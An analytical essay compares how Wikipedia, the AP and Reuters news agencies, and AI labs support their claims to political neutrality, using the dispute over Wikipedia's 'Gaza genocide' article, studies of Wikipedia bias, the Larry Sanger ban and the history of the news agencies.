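# Claims to neutrality: open editorial procedure and closed model training compared

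## What a claim to neutrality has to show

In publishing, neutrality means not favouring a side on a matter where reasonable people disagree. Encyclopedias, news agencies and the companies that build AI chatbots all claim it in some form. Wikipedia, which volunteers write, has a policy of "neutral point of view". The news agencies Associated Press (AP) and Reuters sell the same reports to newspapers and broadcasters of differing politics, so they would lose customers if they got a reputation for taking sides. AI companies, or labs, came to the problem more recently. Their chatbots run on language models, which are programs that learn to write from huge collections of text and then from judgements about which of two answers is better. Either stage can give a model political leanings.

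The leanings matter because they can affect users. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which talking with a politically biased model shaped people's opinions and influenced their decisions. In July 2025 the White House demanded "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labs responded by tuning their models against various neutrality tests.

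Outsiders can see far more of how some publishers work than others. Wikipedia publishes its rules, its editors' arguments and its edit history. News agencies publish their standards and corrections but keep the discussions behind them private. AI labs publish statements of how their models should behave but disclose little about the training that produces the models' behaviour.

### One question, three publishers

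Whether Israel has committed genocide in Gaza is among the most contested questions, and publishers of all three kinds have had to deal with it.

English Wikipedia's article "Gaza genocide" describes, without attributing the claim to anyone, the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people". Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) reports that in early November 2025 Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales objected that the article lacked a neutral point of view because the claim is "highly contested". He did so on the article's talk page, the public page where editors argue about its content. By then, according to Gizmodo, a dispute over neutrality had already led to the article being locked so that nobody could edit it. Editors accused of taking sides can point to the policy, the sources, the argument and the dated record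 of who changed what. These don't make the article neutral, but they let a stranger find out why it reads as it does.

The 2026 edition of AP's Stylebook, a usage manual that many other newsrooms also follow, includes an entry on genocide, according to Masthead's *New Associated Press Stylebook released* (2026). HonestReporting, a group that campaigns against what it regards as anti-Israel bias in the press, says the guidance lets journalists report allegations of genocide if they attribute them, and complains that this lowers the threshold for a very grave accusation. Reuters has a similar rule, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, which says its reporters have been allowed to use "genocide" with attribution since May 2024. TRT World makes the opposite complaint, that the word still hardly appears and that Israel's denials often accompany it. Attribution has plainly not satisfied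 either side. Both accounts of the rules come from hostile critics, so the exact wording may differ.

An agency can at least show its rule, and sometimes roughly how it arrived at it. In ACES's *AP announces stylebook changes; “healthcare” tops list* (2026), the Stylebook's editor, Anna Jo Bratton, says the agenda comes from the news, AP journalists and outside experts, common usage, and linguists. A committee agreed unanimously to make "healthcare" one word. This is an editor's summary, given after the decisions were made, and it would not be enough for a reader who wanted the arguments over "genocide".

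In August 2025 Elon Musk's social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, after it accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. Nobody gave an official explanation, according to the Agence France-Presse report in the South China Morning Post, *Musk’s Grok AI suspended from X after Gaza ‘genocide’ claims*. Grok's account posted several explanations, citing an automated hate-speech flag, a "system error" and some remarks about homicide rates by race. Musk called the suspension "a dumb error" and added that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended", according to Daily Sabah's *xAI's chatbot Grok shut down briefly after Gaza genocide post*. Daily Sabah found that after the account's return, Grok's replies no longer affirmed that there was a "proven genocide", but Middle East Eye found that most of them repeated the accusation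 and some denied it.

Suspending an account is a decision about a social network, and does not show that anyone altered the model. Language models also pick their words partly by chance, so two users can get different answers on the same afternoon. But an outsider could not tell whether the cause was a new rule, a technical fault or chance. Asking the chatbot did not help. Musk's remark is right in general, since a model's explanation of its own behavior is more generated text and cannot replace a record.

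### Neutral in what sense?

These accusations have different targets. Wales's complaint is about output, the words on the page. TRT World also reports that Reuters journalists, in an internal document, criticised the agency for not covering experts' claims of genocide in Gaza while reporting the same charge against Russia in Ukraine more openly. Their complaint is about procedure, because they allege that the agency handled similar cases differently. A lab that publishes a document on how its model should treat political topics is making a claim about intention.

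Intentions, procedures and effects can each be neutral when the others are not, so evidence that one is neutral is weak evidence for the others. A lab may sincerely want an even-handed model and still train it on lopsided data. A scrupulous procedure may produce a sentence that half the readers find outrageous, and a careless publisher may produce a balanced paragraph by luck. Intention is the hardest to establish from outside because, as Fisher and colleagues observe, nobody can fully discern what a decision-maker meant. Effects are also hard to establish, because nobody can be sure what an answer will lead to. Procedures have a practical advantage because they can leave records.

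Fisher and colleagues argue that no output could be neutral in every sense that people care about. They define political neutrality as impartiality, or not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several reasons why it can't be achieved perfectly. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some political outlooks prize more than others. Moderate views are political views too, so the middle of the spectrum isn't neutral. Staying silent isn't neutral either, because inaction tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They also describe technical obstacles. The people who select and label a model's training data bring their own biases to it, and a model that was neutral on average could still give a slanted answer on a particular occasion.

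The argument is good, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. If neutrality presupposes tolerance, it is not neutral between tolerance and intolerance, but it might still be neutral between two tolerant people who disagree about carbon taxes. The point about moderates refutes only the idea that taking the middle position is neutral. The argument does establish that standards of neutrality conflict, so meeting one can mean failing another.

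The conflict is clear in the paper's own remedies. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and set out eight techniques for approximating it. For example, a chatbot asked about Gaza could refuse to answer, avoid the question by offering a related fact, present every reasonable position, or give one position and label it as partial. Refusal leaves the user with nothing, and a model that refuses only one side's questions is biased as a whole. Presenting every reasonable position requires somebody to decide which positions are reasonable, and it may make a weak view look as credible as a strong one.

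Two other techniques on the list contradict each other. Under "uniform neutrality", the model's answer should stay roughly the same whatever it knows about the user. In the paper's notation, this is M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where x is the question and K and L are two different sets of background information. Under "reflective neutrality", each user gets a model whose leaning matches their own. If an Israeli and a Palestinian ask about genocide, a chatbot that gives both the same answer meets the uniform standard but not the reflective one. So anyone who calls a model neutral needs to say which standard they mean.

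### The right to decide

Somebody has to choose the standard, which raises the question of legitimacy, or whether a power to decide is rightful. In the sociological sense, a power is legitimate when the people subject to it widely believe that it is rightful. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the word this way, following the political theorist David Beetham. In the normative sense, a power is legitimate when it is rightful by a defensible moral standard, whatever people believe. A survey could settle only whether a power is legitimate in the sociological sense.

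The best-known evidence on what produces the belief comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler, whose *Why People Obey the Law* drew on interviews with Chicago residents about their dealings with police and courts. Tyler found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair. It helps if they had a chance to speak, if the official seemed even-handed and treated them with respect, and if somebody explained the decision in terms they could follow. This result is encouraging for a publisher who is bound to disappoint one side, but it may not apply as well to chatbots. Tyler's subjects had dealt with an officer or a judge in person, while a chatbot's user sees an answer and may not realise that anybody made a decision.

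Abiri takes up Tyler's finding and asks what law could add. "Thin" legality is the outward form of law, meaning rules that are public, stable and not retroactive, and that officials follow consistently. "Thick" legality also requires the rules to come from a political community, through institutions that its members recognise as speaking for them, with reasons given and a chance to object. On its own, a lab could supply much of thin legality by publishing its rules and keeping to them, but not thick legality, however carefully it drafted the rules.

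Thin legality seems to influence public opinion. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which formal legality, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made government policies seem more legitimate to respondents in China. This held even for online censorship, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. The finding is a reason not to treat public trust as proof of a fair procedure. If legal form can make censorship look legitimate, it can do the same for a lab's rulebook. Abiri calls this danger "legitimacy-washing", which covers publication that constrains nobody and consultation in which nobody has a real voice.

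So we also need a normative account. A useful one comes from health care, where the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked how an insurer could fairly refuse to pay for a treatment. Reasonable people disagree about how to weigh a slim chance of saving one patient against modest benefits for many, and no agreed principle settles it, so Daniels and Sabin looked for a process that the losing side would have reason to accept. They proposed four conditions. Decisions and the grounds for them must be public (publicity). The grounds must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to the problem (relevant reasons). People must be able to challenge a decision, and the decision-maker must be open to revising it in light of new evidence or arguments (revision on appeal). Someone must make sure that the other three conditions are met (enforcement).

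### Six questions

Insurers and publishers both make contested choices on behalf of people who disagree, some of whom will lose, although being refused treatment is more serious than reading a paragraph one dislikes. Together with Abiri's two kinds of legality, the four conditions give six questions to ask anyone who claims to be neutral.

| Question | Where it comes from | What a publisher could produce on Gaza |
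|---|---|---|
| Is the rule public? | Publicity; thin legality | The text of its rule on the word "genocide" |
| Who had a say in it? | Thick legality; Tyler on voice | A list of who wrote the rule and whom they consulted |
| Are reasons recorded? | Relevant reasons | The case for the rule, and the objections to it |
| Can changes be traced? | Thin legality (stable rules) | Dated versions of the rule and of the answer |
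| Is the output checked against the rule? | Enforcement; thin legality (consistency) | Test results on real articles or answers |
| Can an outsider win a correction? | Revision on appeal | Cases in which a complaint changed the text |

A publisher could do well on all six questions and still print something slanted. Wikipedia can show its rules, arguments and edits, but its co-founder has called the Gaza article "particularly egregious". The questions test whether a claim to neutrality has support that others can examine, and the output has to be judged separately.

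Recorded reasons let critics check whether a news organization applies them evenly. In early 2025, after President Trump ordered that the Gulf of Mexico be renamed the Gulf of America, AP told its staff to keep the old name while acknowledging the new one. In guidance that Sentinel Colorado printed, AP explained that the old name was more than 400 years old and that Trump's order carried authority only within the United States, while other countries also border the gulf. AP accepted his change from Denali to Mount McKinley in the same guidance. A bare list of approved names would have looked arbitrary, but the stated reasons let a critic see that a mountain inside Alaska is a different case from a shared sea.

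A published rule gives powerful people something specific to attack. The White House demanded that AP change its style on the Gulf, and when AP did not, it turned an AP reporter away from an Oval Office event, as OPB (2025) reported. A lab that depends on government contracts might hesitate to write down its own rules for that reason.

### The case for judging results

Many people will think that all this asks too much. A private publisher, on their view, owes its readers good work and an honest label. Nobody expects a magazine with a declared political line to open its editorial meetings, and readers who dislike the line can buy another magazine. Fisher and colleagues give this view some support. Companies have free-speech rights of their own, they note, and users often prefer models that share their opinions. A lab might simply label its model's leaning, and a market with many different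 models might supply the balance that no single one has. (They also warn that a label does not remove the harm that biased content can do.)

A more ambitious version of the view requires results that both sides like. Stray and colleagues propose a way to measure this, though they don't argue against procedure. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval, from 0 to 1, that an answer gets from the two sides of an issue. Among the answers that can't be improved for one side without lowering the other's approval, the neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|. They recruited 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues. An answer that gave each side one short paragraph averaged 0.69 among people on the liberal side and 0.68 among those on the conservative side. The default answers of OpenAI's GPT averaged 0.72 and 0.60. On average, people's approval of balanced answers was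 less than 10% below their approval of answers that took their own side, though the difference was 26% for conservatives on abortion.

These numbers are impressive, and no lab had to consult the public about a rulebook to get them. But the participants did not know which model had written each answer, so their approval is weak evidence of whether they would accept a particular company's right to shape it. The researchers also had to choose the issues and decide which question divided the sides on each. They deliberately chose disputes about values, but the dispute over genocide in Gaza is partly about facts and law, so an answer that pleases both sides equally might still be wrong.

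Abiri answers the results view with the example of social media. The platforms gave people far greater access to an audience, but the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. The comparison is persuasive when a large share of the population relies on a few chatbots, and much less so for a small lab with many rivals and a clear label.

Perhaps it is fairest to let the burden of proof depend on the claim. A lab that says its model leans left or right should give users an accurate label, and even that takes some testing. A lab that calls its model neutral based on its results can reasonably decline to let the public vote on its rules, but it still has to name its standard and show its measurements. The labs do not yet fully do this. Stray and colleagues describe the companies' own neutrality benchmarks as proprietary, with opaque methods and no rigorous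 definition of "balance", "bias" or "neutral".

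## How encyclopedias justify neutrality

Encyclopædia Britannica and Wikipedia both promise fair coverage of contested subjects, but they give readers different reasons to believe the promise. Britannica relies on its contributors, whom its editors choose for their authority, objectivity and reputation, and consult when a dispute comes up. *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) describes how the expert and editor negotiate over a draft, fit it to a set length and publish it. They do not usually repeat the process afterwards. The reader gets a finished article, often with the expert's name on it, but never sees the draft, the editor's objections or the expert's answers. If two historians disagree about the causes of a war, the reader has to trust that the editor chose well between them.

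That trust is reasonable enough, because a named expert has a reputation to lose and other experts can attack the article in print. Wikipedia can't offer the same assurance, because its volunteers mostly write under pseudonyms and nobody checks their qualifications. Readers have to rely instead on its editorial procedure, which they can watch at work.

### Rules about views and sources

Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, or NPOV, an article has to represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published on its subject, fairly and in proportion. Editors should describe disputes without joining them. They should attribute opinions to the people who hold them and avoid stating seriously contested claims as facts. They should also avoid presenting uncontested facts as opinions. In one of the policy's examples, an article should not state that genocide is evil, but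 it may report that a particular person called it the epitome of human evil.

Wikipedia calls the "in proportion" requirement due weight. A view gets space according to its prominence in reliable sources, not its popularity with the public or Wikipedia's editors. Views held by only a tiny minority usually get no space, so the article on the Earth does not discuss modern belief in a flat Earth. This standard differs from the balanced approval that Stray and colleagues measured. An answer that gives each side one short paragraph would break the rule when reliable sources heavily favor one side.

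A companion policy, verifiability, requires editors to make sure readers can check claims against a reliable source. Even an editor who is certain that something is true has to find a published source for it. Strangers on the internet rarely settle what is true. Under the two policies, editors instead ask what reliable sources have published, a question they can at least argue about with evidence.

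Editors then have to decide which sources are reliable. They debate this on a public noticeboard, keep a list of the results, and have marked some outlets as generally unreliable. If they classify a group of newspapers as unreliable, the views those newspapers carry lose weight in every article. In 2024 editors classed the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, as an unreliable source on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Anyone can read that discussion, but a critic who thinks the list is skewed will have trouble proving it from an individual article, because the article may follow its sources faithfully.

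### From an edit to a ruling

When an editor changes a sentence, the software keeps both versions and records the time, the account name and any short explanation the editor typed. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, the new version is presumed to have consensus until somebody disputes it or reverts it by restoring the earlier text.

If somebody reverts the edit, both editors should explain themselves and look for a compromise, then take the argument to the article's talk page. Editors who keep reverting each other are "edit warring", and can be blocked by an administrator, an experienced volunteer who can block accounts and lock pages. Arguments on the talk page have to be based on sources, policy or common sense, and "I just don't like it" usually doesn't count.

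Two editors who still disagree can ask a third for a non-binding opinion. Larger groups can open a request for comment, a neutrally worded question that Wikipedia advertises to editors elsewhere on the site. Most people reply with a preference and a reason. An editor called the "closer" then judges the outcome and writes a short statement of the result. The closer is supposed to weigh the quality of the arguments in light of policy rather than count the replies as votes, so a minority with a better case can win.

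According to Wikipedia's guidance on closing discussions, most discussions outside the deletion process never get a formal closing or a summary. A reader who wants to know why a sentence is worded as it is may therefore find a long argument but no recorded decision. When a discussion ends without agreement, the earlier text commonly stays, which favours whoever wrote it first. Contested claims about living people are an exception, as editors often remove them.

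The Arbitration Committee, Wikipedia's top panel of volunteers, can impose binding penalties on editors. It rules on conduct, not on disputes about content, so no body within Wikipedia's community has the final word on what an article says. In January 2025 the committee barred eight editors from editing about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Observers described six of them as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israeli. Such topic bans also cover related parts of other articles. In an example from Wikipedia's banning policy, an editor banned from "weather" may not edit the climate section of the article about California.

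All these steps leave public traces, but a reader can look up everything an account has done without learning who is behind it or who pays them. Discussions on other sites do not count towards consensus, but nobody can stop editors from holding them. In 2008 a pro-Palestinian website published leaked emails that appeared to show a pro-Israel group organising a campaign to influence Wikipedia, and in 2024 reporters found pro-Palestinian editors coordinating their work on the chat service Discord. The Arbitration Committee also takes some evidence in private, for example when publishing it would identify an editor, so in cases about off-site conduct the public may see the ruling without all of the evidence.

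### The Gaza article

The dispute over the article "Gaza genocide" went through most of these procedures. The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, reconstructed the dispute's history in an unfinished draft, which Jimmy Wales complained was potentially misleading about his views. An editor called Crampcomes created the article on 29 December 2023 under the title "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". Six days later an administrator restricted editing to established accounts, which for this subject means accounts at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits. In 2024, after a long discussion that considered at least three titles, editors agreed on "Gaza genocide". Four other requests to rename the article failed, as did two attempts to delete it.

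On 28 October 2025 an administrator called ScottishFinnishRadish locked the article to everyone except administrators. Five days later Wales posted his objection to its unattributed claim of genocide. He had already called the article "one of the worst Wikipedia entries I've seen in a very long time" when a CNN interviewer asked him about it. On the talk page he pointed out that under the policy no consensus of editors can override NPOV. According to Israel National News, he suggested that the article instead open by saying that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had either described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description.

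Other editors objected. One replied that the wording had come from dozens of hours of discussion and many requests for comment. Another asked why Wikipedia should give the opinions of partisan governments and commentators the same weight as those of the United Nations and human rights scholars, whom this editor considered largely impartial. Wales answered that this is "what neutrality demands."

Both sides had support in the policy. Wales relied on the rule against stating seriously contested claims as facts. The editors who opposed him could appeal to due weight, and to the rule against presenting facts as opinions. Which side is right depends on whose disagreement makes a claim "seriously contested". Wales is right if governments count, but if only scholars and expert bodies do, the editors have a strong case, since the article cites a UN commission of inquiry and numerous specialists in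 genocide and international law.

His reading would let any government turn a finding against it into a mere opinion by denying it. The editors' reading also has a drawback, because it let them leave the bodies that reached the finding out of the first sentence. Naming them would have added only a few words, and readers who distrusted those bodies would have known whose judgement it was. NPOV does not specify which reading is correct.

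Wales's public complaint did not change the article's opening, at least for the time being. The version in the Signpost draft, which includes casualty figures from December 2025, still opened by stating the genocide as a fact. Wales had no special power to change it. He gave up his right to ban editors in 2022 and his administrator's rights in 2023, and a spokesperson for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, described him as "one of hundreds of thousands of editors". His failure to get the text changed, despite being a founder, is fairly good evidence that no single person controls it. Several news outlets had also reported that Wales himself locked the article, and anyone could check the log to see who did it and when.

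The wording matters beyond Wikipedia's own readers, since AI chatbots get a large share of their information from the site, as Semafor noted.

### Does the procedure produce neutral articles?

One quarrel can't show whether open editing works in general. Greenstein and Zhu made the most direct comparison of Wikipedia with Britannica. In June 2012 they collected Wikipedia's articles on American politics and matched them with articles on the same topics in Britannica's online edition, producing 3,918 pairs. To measure slant, they used 1,000 phrases that earlier researchers had scored by how often Democrats and Republicans in Congress used them. "Death tax", for instance, is a Republican phrase for the estate tax. A negative score meant a Democratic slant and a positive score a Republican one. Greenstein and Zhu defined bias as the size of the slant in either direction.

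Wikipedia and Britannica both leaned Democratic, but Wikipedia leaned further and had more bias. The difference in slant was statistically significant in only four of 23 subject categories. Wikipedia was more Democratic on civil rights, corporations and government, and more Republican on immigration. Much of the gap in bias came from length. Wikipedia's articles averaged 4,113 words against Britannica's 1,778, and a longer article has more room for loaded phrases. Wikipedia was slightly less biased per word, although Greenstein and Zhu call that difference barely meaningful.

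Revision reduced bias, but slowly. Doubling the number of revisions was associated with a fall in bias of about 0.01 on the study's scale, while doubling an article's length was associated with a rise of about 0.02. By these estimates, an article that doubled in both would become slightly more biased. The average article in the sample had 1,924 revisions from 839 contributors, which was still too few to remove its bias. Only the most heavily revised articles matched Britannica's level of bias.

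Some topics attract loaded language wherever people write about them, but the study largely cancels this out by comparing two articles on the same topic. To check that Britannica's writers had not been reacting to Wikipedia, the researchers repeated the analysis with the 2,855 articles that had already appeared in Britannica's 2001 edition, and got similar results. But counting phrases can't detect a false statement or a missing fact, and a score of zero marks only the midpoint between two American parties. The data are also fourteen years old. The study still casts doubt on the idea that either experts or openness guarantees neutral wording.

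In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied the editors of about 230,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science, using the versions from December 2016. They scored each editor from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on how much text the editor had added to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. They classed an article's editors as polarized if their scores varied widely. Software developed by Wikimedia researchers then graded each article's quality on a six-level scale.

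Polarized teams wrote better articles on all three subjects. A one-unit increase in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher grade by 18.57 for political articles, 2.06 for social issues and 1.90 for science. One unit is nearly the whole scale, the difference between a team whose members all have the same score and a team split evenly between the two extremes. Among all editors of political articles, the variance in scores was only 0.04. An increase of that size improves the odds modestly, multiplying them by 18.57 to the power of 0.04, or about 1.12.

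There are other reasons for caution. The editors' scores correlated at only 0.35 with the party they said they supported, in a check of 28 people. A liberal may, for example, spend years correcting articles about conservatives. Nobody assigned editors to teams at random, so people who choose to work with opponents may be better editors. The software also graded quality rather than neutrality, and a thorough, well-referenced article can still favor one side.

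The findings about talk pages are more relevant to procedure. The most polarized third of teams discussed a slightly narrower range of topics than the least polarized third (by 5.6%) but used a more varied vocabulary (by 23.4%). Polarized teams argued at greater length and with less abuse. They also cited Wikipedia's policies more often, above all NPOV and the ban on original research, which suggests that opponents do use the rules as common ground. However, editors who responded to the researchers' survey said that conflicts were more bitter when a lone objector took on a like-minded group, and that these often ended in bans.

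The procedure depends on enough people with different views taking part. In Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia for 25 years, says that the most popular articles are informative and comprehensive but that "second-tier" ones do not consistently get the same attention. She has recently corrected bias and disinformation in articles on AI regulation, Balkan politicians and wealthy businessmen. The same NPOV policy applies to such articles, but it protects readers much less until an editor like her corrects them.

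### Charges of capture

Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder and a fierce critic of the site, argues in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus* that editors have changed what consensus means. He says that in Wikipedia's early days they sought agreement on how to describe a dispute fairly. Now, he says, the editor who closes a discussion decides which side has the better arguments, and editors use the resulting "consensus" to silence everyone else. His examples are the Gaza article and the one on the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory.

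His remedy is to separate substantive questions from editorial ones. Editors should not try to settle the substantive question of whether Israel committed genocide. Consensus should deal only with editorial questions, such as how the article should characterise the different views on genocide. The distinction is useful, and it would probably have given Wales the opening sentence he wanted. But editors can't answer the editorial question without partly addressing the substantive one. To decide how much room a view deserves, they have to judge how well reliable sources support it. Otherwise, they would also have to give space to the view that the Earth is flat.

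In June 2026 Sanger proposed a group called WikiProject Intellectual Diversity. He told Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, that it would, among other things, counter bias against "currently disfavoured views and groups", including Jewish and pro-Israel views. While editors were debating whether to recognise the group, Sanger posted a link to the debate to his roughly 90,000 followers on X. "Lots opposed. Also lots in favor," he told them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*.

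Wikipedia forbids canvassing, which means recruiting people to a discussion in a way that favours one side. Editors discussed a complaint against Sanger, and on 22 June the administrator ScottishFinnishRadish found a clear consensus to ban him from the site. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reprints the closing statement, which cites canvassing, a failure to contribute constructively to the encyclopedia, and many editors' concern that Sanger had in effect called for "outing", or exposing the real identities of pseudonymous editors. Some participants had proposed milder penalties, such as a topic ban, but those did not reach consensus. ScottishFinnishRadish had also locked the Gaza article eight months earlier. That may only be because few people volunteer for the ugliest disputes, but anyone who suspects a different reason can check the account's other decisions.

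The editors first imposed the ban before the discussion had been open for 72 hours, the minimum under their own rules. Somebody lifted it, and a second administrator restored it about ten hours later, once the 72 hours had passed.

Sanger denies canvassing. In a statement to 404 Media, he called the discussion a "kangaroo court" with no formal charges, no designated prosecutor and no separation between prosecutor and judge. Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator, replied that Sanger had ignored a warning about similar behaviour two months earlier and was trying to turn an open discussion into a pseudo-legal trial. DT Next's *Editing ban* reports that a Wikimedia Foundation press officer also gave canvassing as the reason for the ban. Techdirt's Gustafson explains that editors take canvassing so seriously because they can inspect one another's past edits for bias and conflicts of interest, but can't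 do that with a crowd one person has invited from outside.

Her defence of the rule is convincing, because a procedure that relies on argument among whoever takes part is easy to flood. The penalty is harder to defend. Sanger's essay quotes advice that whoever closes a discussion should give canvassed editors' views little or no weight, so Wikipedia could have protected the discussion without expelling him. Some editors agreed, and one argued in the comments below the report by Bri and colleagues that a reprimand and a short block would have been enough. Others replied that Sanger had endangered individual editors, and that repressive governments have jailed editors whose identities became known. The ban does not settle whether Sanger is right about bias.

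Sanger went further in the Washington Examiner's *I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show* (2026), claiming that a few hundred anonymous people dominate the site and that somebody probably pays some of them. He has no proof that administrators take money, but he fairly asks how anyone could tell. He cites a January 2026 investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which reported that a London public relations firm had been rewriting Wikipedia for governments and billionaires.

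Sanger proposes requiring administrators to identify themselves, as Dariusz Jemielniak, a faculty associate, notes in the Berkman Klein Center's *A Wikipedia Founder Is Barred From Editing Articles on the Site* (2026). Real names would make conflicts of interest easier to find, but they would also make editors easier to threaten. Wikipedia can probably justify keeping pseudonyms, but if it does, it can't claim to show readers who makes editorial decisions.

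In October 2026 the ADL published *Damage Done*, a follow-up to an earlier report on Wikipedia, complaining that bias still shapes the site and that even the work of banned editors remains unreviewed. The ADL is not a neutral party, since Wikipedia's editors have passed judgment on its own reliability. But the complaint fits the way the procedure works. The Arbitration Committee punishes editors without reviewing their content, and an edit is presumed to have consensus until somebody objects, so banning an editor does not remove what the editor wrote.

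Wikipedia's defenders could answer that a person who behaved badly may still have written accurate sentences, and that anybody can look up a banned account's edits and challenge each of them. Other editors will already have checked many of these edits on busy articles, but may not have on quiet ones. On this subject, however, only people with 500 edits can make such challenges, which excludes nearly all of the readers who might notice a problem.

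Capture on a larger scale has happened outside the English edition. Each language has its own community of editors, and far-right nationalists controlled the Croatian one for most of the 2010s, even though all the edits were public. Cases like this are the argument for a common standard of neutrality across languages. Wales told editors on the Gaza talk page that he had been leading a working group on neutral point of view and studying neutrality across many articles, including those about Zionism. The Wikimedia Foundation has the legal power to overrule editors, so it could impose a standard if they refused to adopt one. But Wikipedia's claim to legitimacy rests largely on editors governing themselves, and an order from the Foundation would damage that claim.

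### Wikipedia's answers to the six questions

Wikipedia is strongest on tracing changes and weakest on checking the output. Nobody there routinely tests articles against NPOV, but researchers can download the whole text and its history. This let Shi and colleagues study hundreds of thousands of articles without relying on Wikipedia's own account of how editors behaved. Britannica could produce few documents to answer most of the questions, yet its articles were slightly less slanted overall than Wikipedia's.

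| Question | Wikipedia's answer | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rule public? | Yes, including the list of unreliable sources | Editors disagree about what "seriously contested" means |
| Who had a say in it? | Any editor who joined the discussion | Participants select themselves, and most readers never take part |
| Are reasons recorded? | Usually, on talk pages and in closing statements | Most discussions end without a summary, and some coordination happens off-site |
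| Can changes be traced? | Yes, to a date and an account | The account may not lead to a person or a paymaster |
| Is the output checked against the rule? | Yes, by any editor or researcher who takes an interest | Quiet articles may wait a long time, and bans do not trigger a review |
| Can an outsider win a correction? | Yes, with good sources and patience | New accounts can't edit some subjects, and no one in the community has the final say on content |

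## How news agencies justify neutrality

AP and Reuters don't publish their editors' discussions, so readers can't look up the argument behind a disputed sentence as they usually can on Wikipedia. The agencies ask for trust on other grounds, the oldest of which is commercial.

### One report for many customers

In 1846 a group of New York newspapers founded AP to share the cost of getting news from the war with Mexico. AP's customers soon included papers that supported rival parties, and editors who wanted partisan comment could add their own at no cost. Lawrence Gobright, AP's Washington correspondent during the Civil War, said he kept to the facts because his dispatches went to papers "of all manner of politics".

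There is some evidence that this habit spread to the papers themselves. In *News Bias and the Telegraph* (1967), the journalism scholar Donald Shaw examined how Wisconsin newspapers covered presidential campaigns between 1852 and 1916. Slanted coverage fell sharply in the early 1880s, as the papers came to rely more on telegraph news. That is only a correlation, and newspapers were changing in other ways at the time.

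The sociologist Michael Schudson doubts that commerce explains much. In *Discovering the News* (1978) he argues that AP's style did not become the general standard of American journalism in the nineteenth century, and that objectivity became an ideal only after the First World War. By then reporters had learned from wartime propaganda and the new trade of public relations that supposed facts could be manufactured, and they wanted a discipline that would protect them. Schudson later added that a business motive may explain why people follow a practice, but not why they come to think breaking it is wrong.

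His argument is mainly about newspapers, so the commercial explanation could still hold for the agencies. The presidential election of 1876 is harder to reconcile with it. William Henry Smith, who ran the Western Associated Press, was a friend and ally of the Republican candidate, Rutherford Hayes, and used the wire to help him. Critics called it the "Hayesociated Press". Its Democratic customers had good reason to object, but AP was closely allied with Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, and they had no comparable service to switch to. So having customers from both parties keeps an agency neutral only if those customers can leave.

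Newspapers today can stop using a news agency. In 2024 the American chains Gannett and McClatchy said they would stop using AP's journalism. They cited cost rather than bias, but newspapers could also drop an agency if they thought its coverage was politically biased.

### Owners and trustees

Both agencies also point to their ownership. Associated Press (2025) calls itself a news cooperative in a brief to a federal appeals court. It is a non-profit whose member newspapers and broadcasters elect its board, so no single proprietor can dictate its editorial position. But members of a cooperative can also use it for their own benefit. AP's bylaws helped members keep local competitors out until the Supreme Court ruled against AP under antitrust law in 1945.

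Reuters has a formal guarantee of neutrality, the Reuters Trust Principles. The newspaper owners who controlled the agency agreed on them in 1941, when the British government had a wartime interest in what Reuters reported. Under the principles, Reuters must never pass into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction", and must preserve its integrity, independence and freedom from bias. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave a special "founders share" to a company run by trustees, who can use it to outvote all other shareholders if anyone tries to take control in breach of the principles.

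The guarantee depends on how firmly the trustees enforce it. In 2008 they allowed the Canadian company Thomson to buy Reuters, although this gave the Thomson family's holding company a majority of the combined business. They accepted the family's promise to uphold the principles, and probably thought that Reuters needed a strong owner. A majority shareholder is still hard to reconcile with the 1941 wording of the principles.

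A more serious failure stayed secret for about fifty years. In January 2020 Reuters reported, from declassified documents, that the British government had paid for some of the agency's foreign coverage in the 1960s and 1970s and had hidden the payments by passing them through the BBC. The documents do not prove that officials dictated any stories. Reuters said that the arrangement was inconsistent with its Trust Principles and that it would not do the same now. Its readers had relied on those principles throughout and had no way to discover the breach.

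### What readers see

The agencies' working rules are more detailed than their principles. AP's statement of news values lets reporters use an anonymous source only if the material is information rather than opinion, is vital to the report, and is available only on condition of anonymity. The source must be reliable and in a position to know. A manager must know who the source is and approve the use. AP must also label corrections as corrections, not as updates.

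On 15 November 2022 AP reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland and killed two people. It relied on one anonymous American intelligence official, although it ordinarily requires more than one source when sources are anonymous. The missile had most likely come from Ukraine's own air defences. AP withdrew the story, published a correction that described the mistake and its source, and fired the reporter.

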